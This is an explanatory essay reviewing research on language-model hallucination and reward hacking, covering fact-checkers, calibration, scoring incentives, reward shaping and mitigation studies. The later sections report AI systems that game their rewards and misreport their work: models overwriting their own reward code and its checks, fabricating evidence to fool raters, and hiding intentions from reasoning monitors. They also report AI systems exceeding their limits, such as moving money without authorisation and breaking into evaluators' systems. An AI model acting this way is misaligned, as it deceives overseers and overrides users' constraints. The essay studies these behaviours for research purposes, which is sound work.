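Weng reports that SAFE works better than human annotators at a twentieth of the cost. It agreed with them 72% of the time and was right in 76% of the disagreements. The comparison covered about 16,000 facts, which implies some 4,500 disagreements. The researchers judged a sample of 100 of them, according to VentureBeat's *Google DeepMind unveils superhuman AI system that excels in fact-checking*. Sampling error alone means the true share could be between roughly 68% and 84%. Even at 68%, SAFE would be right more often than the raters when they disagreed, but the sample leaves out facts on which SAFE and the raters made the same mistake.

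The AI researcher Gary Marcus objected that "superhuman" might only mean better than an underpaid crowd worker. This is a little unfair to the raters. Wei and colleagues reused the labels from Min and colleagues' FActScore study, which hired freelancers who listed fact-checking as their expertise, passed a two-hour test and earned 15 to 25 dollars an hour. The bigger problem is that the raters had to judge whether English Wikipedia supported each fact, whereas SAFE could search the web. A rater who correctly found nothing in Wikipedia would lose to SAFE if the fact appeared on another site. Only a tenth of the items had a second rater to catch mistakes.

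Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran a fairer comparison in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, where three annotators with full internet access judged each of 786 facts. SAFE matched the majority verdict 84% of the time and FActScore's automatic version 70%. Their own checker, which tries Wikipedia first and makes a single Google search only if that fails, reached 89%. SAFE is therefore useful and cheap, but its verdicts still differ from those of careful people on about one fact in six, and there is little evidence that it is better than they are.

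### Calibration before and after RLHF

A model can indicate when it lacks the knowledge to answer only if something in it tracks how likely it is to be right. Weng reports an encouraging result by Kadavath and colleagues (2022), who gave language models multiple-choice questions with lettered options and measured the probability the models assigned to each letter. The models were well calibrated, so about 70% of the answers to which they assigned a probability of 70% were correct.

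RLHF made calibration worse, but Kadavath and colleagues found that a higher sampling temperature improved it again. Raising the temperature flattens the probabilities. With two options, going from 1 to 2 turns 90% and 10% into 75% and 25%. The improvement from such a simple correction suggests that RLHF mostly exaggerated the model's confidence and left much of the information about its uncertainty intact. OpenAI published a similar comparison of GPT-4 before and after RLHF, also on multiple-choice questions. Open-ended writing has no short list of options to compare, so neither result shows that a chatbot could flag the doubtful sentence in a biography.

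### Three ways to reduce hallucination

Weng reviews many remedies, most of which rely on looking up information, having the model check its own output, or training it further.

RARR, by Gao and colleagues, retrieves evidence after the model has answered. A language model writes search queries covering the claims in the answer, and a second model keeps the most relevant page for each query. The system then compares each page with the text and edits only where the two disagree, changing as little as possible. It also returns a list of the evidence. The researchers measured both how much of the revised text the evidence supported and how much of the original survived, since a system scored only on support could do well by deleting everything doubtful. Because RARR edits only where it finds disagreement, a made-up minor incident that no web page mentions would presumably stay in the text.

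Chain-of-Verification, by Dhuliawala and colleagues, uses no outside source. The model drafts an answer, writes questions that would check it, answers those questions and revises the draft. If the draft gives the wrong year for a treaty, for example, one question might be when the countries signed it. The model should answer without seeing the draft, because otherwise it tends to repeat the same error. The method works because models answer short questions more accurately than they write long texts. It can't correct a falsehood the model has learned well, such as the one about knuckles, because the model will repeat it when answering the question.

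FLAME, by Lin and colleagues, changes the training to address a problem with ordinary RLHF, which can lower factuality because raters often prefer longer, more detailed answers. Zhao and colleagues later measured the effect of length by asking GPT-4o for biographies. At about 100 words, 94.5% of the facts were correct, compared with 90.5% at about 500 words, apparently because the model ran out of facts it had learned well.

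FLAME uses FActScore as a reward for factuality in preference training. The researchers also tried teaching the model to prefer answers written with the help of retrieved documents. This worked poorly, probably because the documents contained facts the model did not know, which would fit the findings of Gekhman and colleagues. They recommend training on the model's own answers instead. A reward based on FActScore must be balanced against helpfulness, or the model could raise its score by saying very little.

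### Tests that reward guessing

The essay has little on why models keep guessing after all this training. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues give a two-part explanation in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025). Three of the four authors worked at OpenAI, and Nature published a version in May 2026 as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*.

The first part concerns pre-training. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model can only memorise them. The share of facts that appear exactly once in the data can be used to estimate how many more never appear. A well-calibrated model has to leave some probability for those unseen facts, and since each birthday has 364 wrong dates and one right one, nearly all of that probability falls on errors. If 20% of birthdays appear once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. This holds even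 if the training data contain no errors, and assuming error-free data also removes the conflict between "ungrounded" and "false" in the knuckles example.

The bound applies only to models that have just finished pre-training. Later training could teach a model to abstain, and the second part of the argument is about why it often doesn't. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with any chance of being right scores higher on average than abstaining. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined gave no credit for admitting ignorance.

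They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above a threshold t. A correct answer earns 1 point, an error loses t/(1 − t) points, and abstaining scores 0. Answering with confidence p then has an expected score of p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t), which is above zero exactly when p is above t. The paper lists a penalty of 2 for a threshold of 0.75, but the formula gives 3. The table shows the expected score for answering.

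| Chance of being right | No penalty | t = 0.5 (penalty 1) | t = 0.75 (penalty 3) | t = 0.9 (penalty 9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

*Incentives or Ontology?* (2025) rejects the idea that models guess. It argues that a model never chooses between answering and abstaining but only computes the next token, and that incentives change the style of what it generates. This describes the mechanism correctly, but "I don't know" is also a string of tokens, and training can make it more likely. Gekhman and colleagues had done this with relabelled examples. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) used reinforcement learning and found that moderate rewards for abstaining reduced wrong answers without severely reducing performance, particularly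 in larger models.

A more serious objection is that the argument doesn't show how much hallucination the scoring causes. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out that Kalai and colleagues name both missing knowledge and bad incentives but do not separate their effects by experiment. Benchmarks also influence training only as far as developers train towards them, and RLHF can favour confident answers for other reasons. Finally, the penalty helps only if the model's confidence is accurate. A model that is 95% confident but has only a 60% chance of being right will answer at the 0.9 threshold and lose three points a question on average. That loss would at least give its developer a reason to fix the calibration.

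### Hallucination rates since the essay

A few months after Weng's essay, OpenAI released SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. Graders mark each answer as correct, incorrect or not attempted, so the test can measure whether a model meets both of her demands, to be factual and to admit when it doesn't know. In OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA*, the reasoning models o1-mini and o1-preview declined to answer more often than GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o, possibly because the extra thinking helped them recognize what they didn't know.

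OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary of the paper by Kalai and colleagues, compares two later models on SimpleQA:

| | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |

A leaderboard ranked by accuracy would put o4-mini first. With a penalty of one point per error, o4-mini would score −51 per hundred questions and gpt-5-thinking-mini would score −4.

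PersonQA, another OpenAI test, consists of questions on public facts about people. In the April 2025 system card for o3 and o4-mini, OpenAI reported hallucination rates of 33% and 48% on this test, compared with 16% for the older o1, so newer models did not reliably hallucinate less, at least when they had to answer from memory.

The website Live in the Future lists 2026 models' hallucination rates on AA-Omniscience, a knowledge test from the company Artificial Analysis: 86% for GPT-5.5, 50% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and 36% for Claude Opus 4.7. The rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not answer correctly; most of the others are abstentions. GPT-5.5 answered 57% of all questions correctly, so it gave wrong answers to 86% of the other 43%, or about 37% of the whole test. By the same measure, o4-mini's rate on SimpleQA would be 99% and gpt-5-thinking-mini's 33%.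 GPT-5.5 answered many questions correctly but seldom abstained on the rest, as Kalai and colleagues would expect from a model built to do well on accuracy.

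## Reward hacking and its neighbouring concepts

A benchmark that gives no credit for "I don't know" rewards a model for guessing, which its designers did not intend. A score can diverge from its purpose in the same way wherever a program learns from rewards. In *Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, Weng (2024) defines reward hacking as an agent exploiting flaws or ambiguities in the reward function to get high reward without genuinely learning or completing the intended task.

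Weng divides reward hacking into two kinds. In the first, the designers have misspecified the environment or the goal, so the agent collects reward for something they did not want. For example, a program playing the boat-racing game Coast Runners received extra reward for hitting green blocks, and it learned to go in circles hitting the same blocks instead of finishing the race. The second kind is reward tampering, in which the agent interferes with the reward mechanism itself. It may change the code that computes the reward or the information the code takes in.

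Weng doesn't name the researchers who treat tampering as separate from reward hacking, but there is a reasonable case for the separation. Designers could in principle fix a misspecified reward by writing a better one, whereas an agent able to edit its reward function could overwrite even a perfect one. The border is hard to draw, though. One of Weng's examples is a robot hand that learned to place itself between an object and the camera, which made people think it had grasped the object. The hand didn't change the reward function, but it changed the information the reward depended on, which counts as tampering by her wording. Her broad definition of reward hacking covers the example whether or not it is classed as tampering.

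### Terms that overlap with reward hacking

Krakovna and colleagues defined specification gaming in 2020 as behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the desired result. The specification may be a written instruction, so the term also covers systems that receive no reward. Most reward hacking of Weng's first kind is specification gaming. Tampering fits the definition less well, because a program that overwrites its reward has arguably changed the specification instead of satisfying it.

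Goal misgeneralization can happen even when the reward is correct. The program that learned to run to the coin's usual place earned its training reward as intended, but running there earned nothing once the testers moved the coin. Weng lists goal misgeneralization among concepts that refer to some form of reward hacking, but it doesn't meet her own definition, because the program doesn't get a high reward. The remedy also differs, since placing the coin at random in a small share of training runs made the failure less common without any change to the reward.

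A formal definition from 2022 describes rewards instead of behaviour. A proxy reward is hackable if some change of policy (the rule by which an agent picks its actions) raises the expected proxy reward and lowers the expected true reward. A reward can therefore be hackable before any agent has found the exploit. If the agent may adopt any policy and neither reward is constant, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does. Cassidy Laidlaw, in the talk *A New Definition & Improved Mitigation for Reward Hacking*, says people mostly know reward hacking when they see it, and thinks the difficulty of defining it formally has held back better mitigation.

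Some writers use the term "reward hacking" more broadly than Weng. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a review from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, applies it to a classifier that involved no reinforcement learning and diagnosed pneumonia partly by recognising which hospital had taken the scan. Weng calls such shortcuts closely related to reward hacking but discusses them separately.

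### The bicycle and reward shaping

Reward shaping adds extra rewards to guide a program towards a distant goal. Weng's example is a simulated bicycle that gains reward whenever it gets closer to its goal and loses none when it moves away, so it may learn to ride in tiny circles around the goal. (The circles would have to be off-centre, since a circle centred on the goal never brings the bicycle closer.) In the original 1998 experiment, which Klassen (2016) quotes in the slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, the bicycle circled its starting point instead, at a radius of 20 to 50 metres. In both versions, reward accumulates because the bicycle gains some on one part of each lap and loses none on the rest.

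Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed how to remove this profit. The designer gives every state s a potential Φ(s), for instance a number that grows as the bicycle nears the goal. The extra reward for moving from s to s′ is then

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor, a number no greater than 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

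In Klassen's example, every step along a row of positions gives a reward of −1 and reaching the goal gives 100. If the designer adds a bonus of 3 for each step forward, one step forward and one back gives a total reward of (−1 + 3) − 1 = 1, and the bicycle can repeat this for ever. If the bonus instead comes from a potential that rises by 3 with each position, and γ is 1, a step forward still adds 3 but a step back subtracts 3. The round trip then gives (−1 + 3) + (−1 − 3) = −2, the same as with no bonus.

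In the sum of the discounted bonuses, the potential of each state after the first is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels. If γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded, the total over an endless ride is −Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state. This total is the same for every route, so whichever policy was best before remains best. Weng writes that the discounted bonuses sum to zero, but on an endless ride that is true only if the starting potential is zero.

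The guarantee covers the bonus alone. If the original reward described the task badly, shaping of this form preserves the flaw.

### Hacking without training

Weng defines reward hacking in terms of a reinforcement learning agent, but she also covers in-context reward hacking, where the model's weights never change. In an experiment by Pan and colleagues (2023), the same model wrote, judged and revised an essay over several rounds. The judge's scores diverged from those of human raters, more so with GPT-3.5 as judge than with GPT-4. In a 2024 follow-up, a model rewrote tweets to attract more engagement, and the tweets became more toxic. Another model, which was paying a user's invoices, moved money from other accounts without authorisation after an insufficient-funds error.

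The essay experiment fits the definition well enough if training is not required, because the author could raise the score without improving the essay. The invoice case fits less well, because the agent had only an instruction and some error messages. It followed the instruction but violated a constraint that the user had presumably taken for granted, so specification gaming seems the better term. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into outside systems. According to the evaluation group METR, they did so mainly to learn how their evaluators scored them. By the same reasoning, they were reward hacking only to the extent that they used that knowledge to score well without doing the task.

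### Gold, human and proxy reward

In RLHF, developers have no true reward function to check the score against. Weng distinguishes three rewards. The gold or oracle reward expresses what the designers want. The human reward is what raters give, under time pressure and with mistakes. The proxy reward is the reward model's prediction of the human reward, and it adds errors of its own. An answer that cites an invented study deserves a low gold reward, but a hurried rater might approve it, and the reward model might then learn to favour anything that looks like a citation.

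Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how the gold-standard reward changes as optimisation against a proxy increases. Human labels would have been too expensive, so they used a 6-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard and trained smaller proxies, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its labels.

They measured the amount of optimisation as the KL divergence between the optimised model and the original. This is the average of log(p(y)/q(y)) over answers y sampled from the optimised model, where p(y) is the answer's probability under that model and q(y) is its probability under the original. The divergence is 0 if the models are identical. If the optimised model is twice as likely as the original to write each answer it gives, the divergence is log 2, or about 0.69.

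The simplest form of optimisation they tested was best-of-n sampling, in which the model writes n answers and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the gold reward followed the curve

R = d(α − βd)

The researchers fitted α and β to the data, and both depend on the size of the proxy. The table uses α = 1 and β = 0.1 for illustration.

| d | 0 | 2 | 5 | 8 | 10 |
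|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold reward | 0 | 1.6 | 2.5 | 1.6 | 0 |

The gold reward peaks at d = 5 and returns to zero at d = 10, where the chosen answers are no better than the original model's. The proxy reward keeps rising, so a developer who watched only the proxy would see steady progress. In best-of-n sampling, d grows slowly with the number of answers, and picking from 1,000 gives a d of only about 2.4. Reinforcement learning can reach much larger values of d, and its gold reward followed a slightly different curve, d(α − β log d).

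More training data for the reward model raised the gold reward and reduced over-optimisation. The usual KL divergence penalty had much the same effect on the gold reward as stopping training early.

### Raters who approve wrong answers

Gao and colleagues' gold standard was itself a reward model, so the experiment leaves out the mistakes human raters make. Wen and colleagues (2024) studied these mistakes directly. They trained models with RLHF, then gave people a few minutes to judge answers to reading-comprehension questions and programming problems. RLHF increased approval but not necessarily correctness. The false positive rate, the share of wrong answers people accepted as right, rose by 24.1 percentage points on the reading questions and 18.3 on the programs. Between 70% and 90% of the evaluators made more errors after RLHF, although they tried as hard as before.

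Without being told to mislead anyone, the models had learned to fabricate convincing evidence and to build coherent arguments around subtle fallacies. Their incorrect programs were more complex and harder to check. More time would presumably have helped the evaluators, but raters who supply training data also work under time limits.

Weng reports related problems in human preference data and in automatic graders. Sharma and colleagues analysed a set of human preferences and found that agreement with the user's beliefs best predicted which answer people preferred. Developers can use a language model as the grader instead, but Wang and colleagues found that GPT-4 consistently gave high scores to the answer shown first, even when told to ignore the order. Combining scores from both orders reduces this bias.

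### From flattery to tampering

Denison and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model that learns minor exploits will go on to serious ones. They trained a version of Claude 2 that had learned to be helpful but not harmless on a series of increasingly serious exploits:

1. The model earned reward by agreeing with a user's political views.
2. It earned reward by praising a poem that it could read in the user's files.
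3. It had to complete a checklist, and could earn reward by editing the list to mark every item as done.
4. In the final test, it had to report how many training episodes had elapsed, in a directory that contained a mock copy of its own training code. It could edit the file that computed its reward, as well as another file that checked for such edits.

Training on the earlier tasks made exploits more common on the later ones. In the final test, the model overwrote its reward 45 times in 32,768 attempts, and in 7 of those cases it also altered the check. Without this training, the model never tampered in 100,000 attempts. Weng's figure of less than one in a thousand refers to cases where the model both overwrote its reward and avoided detection, so it is consistent with the 7 cases. Training the model not to flatter in the first two tasks made tampering less likely.

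The result gives some support to Weng's decision to count tampering as reward hacking, since practice at other exploits led to tampering. It is weaker evidence about ordinary training, because the researchers designed the sequence to encourage exploits and made the reward file easy to access.

### Whether more capable models hack more

Weng expects reward hacking to become more common as models improve, because a more intelligent agent is better at finding flaws in the reward. Her main evidence comes from Pan and colleagues (2022), who combined four simulated environments with nine misspecified rewards. Larger models generally earned more proxy reward and less true reward. With longer training, proxy and true reward rose together at first, but true reward later fell.

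Gao and colleagues' results don't fit this pattern. They compared policies of two sizes, and the larger one gained less from optimisation. Weng adds that larger policies over-optimised less, although Gao and colleagues describe the amounts of over-optimisation as very similar. The results may differ from Pan and colleagues' because a larger language model already gives good answers before RLHF and has less to gain, while Pan and colleagues' agents had to learn their tasks from scratch.

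The evidence from recent models is also mixed. Rogero cites a study by the coding company Cursor in which more capable models generally hacked more, except for GPT models, and a benchmark called ImpossibleBench with a similar result except for Claude models. On a third test, SpecBench, more capable models hacked less.

A model's ability to find exploits is distinct from its tendency to use them. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes two models, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B, fine-tuned on examples of exploits. When prompted to look for new types of exploits, both found about 35% of them. Without that prompt, GPT-OSS still exploited about 25% of cases and Qwen fewer than 5%. Weng's argument about ability is convincing, but training seems to strongly affect whether a model uses that ability.

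### Mitigations in the essay

Weng reviews three ways to mitigate reward hacking and says the list isn't exhaustive. The first is to improve the training algorithm or its environment. She lists ten ideas from Amodei and colleagues (2016), such as capping the reward, combining several rewards, and isolating the agent from the code that scores it. She also describes decoupled approval, in which a person gives feedback on an action sampled separately from the one the agent takes, so that the action cannot corrupt its own feedback.

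The second approach is to detect hacking by comparing an agent's behaviour with a trusted agent's. Pan and colleagues tried several detectors, but none scored above 60% in every environment, where guessing would score 50%. The third approach is to examine the preference data. Revel and colleagues found that a reward model disagreed with the human choice on more than a quarter of the pairs in one widely used dataset.

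Weng had hoped to write a separate post on mitigation, but her blog's index did not list one by June 2026. The only entry newer than her reward hacking post, from May 2025, was about how models use thinking time.

Her review leaves out a method from her own team. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (2024), by Mu, Helyar and colleagues including Weng, replaces part of the human feedback on safety with written rules. A rule might require a refusal to include a short apology and no judgmental language. A language model estimates whether an answer has each of these features, and the method adds a weighted sum of the estimates to the reward model's score. Developers can change the desired behaviour by editing a rule instead of collecting new judgments. On a measure that balances safety against needless refusals, the method scored 97.1, compared with 91.7 for training on human feedback.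 Explicit rules are easier to inspect than raters' habits, but the model that applies them is still a proxy and could have exploitable flaws.

### Measurements and mitigations since 2025

In June 2025, METR reported reward hacking in several frontier models. Rogero reproduces its results for different wordings of a programming task:

| Wording | Attempts with reward hacking |
|---|---|
| Original task | 80% |
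| Request to keep to the intended methods | 95% |
| Request not to cheat | 80% |
| Request not to reward hack | 70% |
| Statement that the work would help Alzheimer's research | 70% |

All the rates are multiples of 5%, so METR may have made only about twenty attempts with each wording. If so, the differences between wordings could easily be due to chance, but asking the model not to cheat clearly did not solve the problem.

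In November 2025, Anthropic found that as a model learned to reward hack, it also became much more likely to deceive people, disrupt monitoring and sabotage safety research. Its researchers had given the model documents describing ways to cheat and then trained it on real coding tasks where those methods worked. RLHF removed the harmful behaviour from casual chats but not from more complex tasks. Inoculation prompting worked better. Developers using this method tell the model during training that reward hacking is acceptable, so that it does not learn to hack against instructions. According to Rogero, nobody fully understands why this works, and later research has found gaps in it.

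Inoculation also did worse than two simpler methods in *Countdown-Code* (2026), an experiment with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. All the methods compared held the hacking rate below 20%, but only penalising detected hacks and removing hacks from the fine-tuning data preserved performance on the real task. With clean data, the hacking rate stayed near zero throughout reinforcement learning. Stronger penalties also reduced hacking on other programming tests, from 38% to 15% on one and from 14% to 3% on another. Both methods need a way to recognise hacks, which is easier in a small test environment than in open-ended work.

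*Mitigating Reward Hacking as Institutional Design* (2026) points out that if developers add a monitor's verdict to the reward, the model optimises against the monitor as well. OpenAI researchers saw this in 2025, when models trained against a monitor of their written reasoning learned to hide their intentions and continued to reward hack.

Some newer methods try to suppress hacking without detecting individual exploits. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), a model undergoing ordinary reinforcement learning on coding tasks reached a hacking rate of 49.8%, counting only responses that faked a passing test and gave a wrong solution. Adding a penalty term suppressed the hacking while keeping the gain in accuracy. In *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026), Deng, Huang and colleagues restricted weight updates to directions typical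 of training runs without hacking. This delayed the exploits, but they might still have appeared in a longer run.

Developers can also block the exploits directly. A common exploit in bug-fixing tasks is to find the published fix and copy it. According to Rogero, Cursor's audit attributed 63% of Claude Opus 4.8 Max's successful solutions on the SWE-bench Pro benchmark to retrieving a known fix. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes how the MiMo developers responded to the same problem. They prepared and screened the training environments, audited them throughout, and trained the model on corrected versions of its own faulty reasoning.

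Weng (2026) returns briefly to reward hacking in *Harness Engineering for Self-Improvement*, listing it among the open problems for systems that improve themselves. She proposes keeping the evaluator and permission controls where the system cannot edit them, along with held-out tests and human review at important decisions. These measures would make tampering harder, but a model could still exploit a badly specified score.
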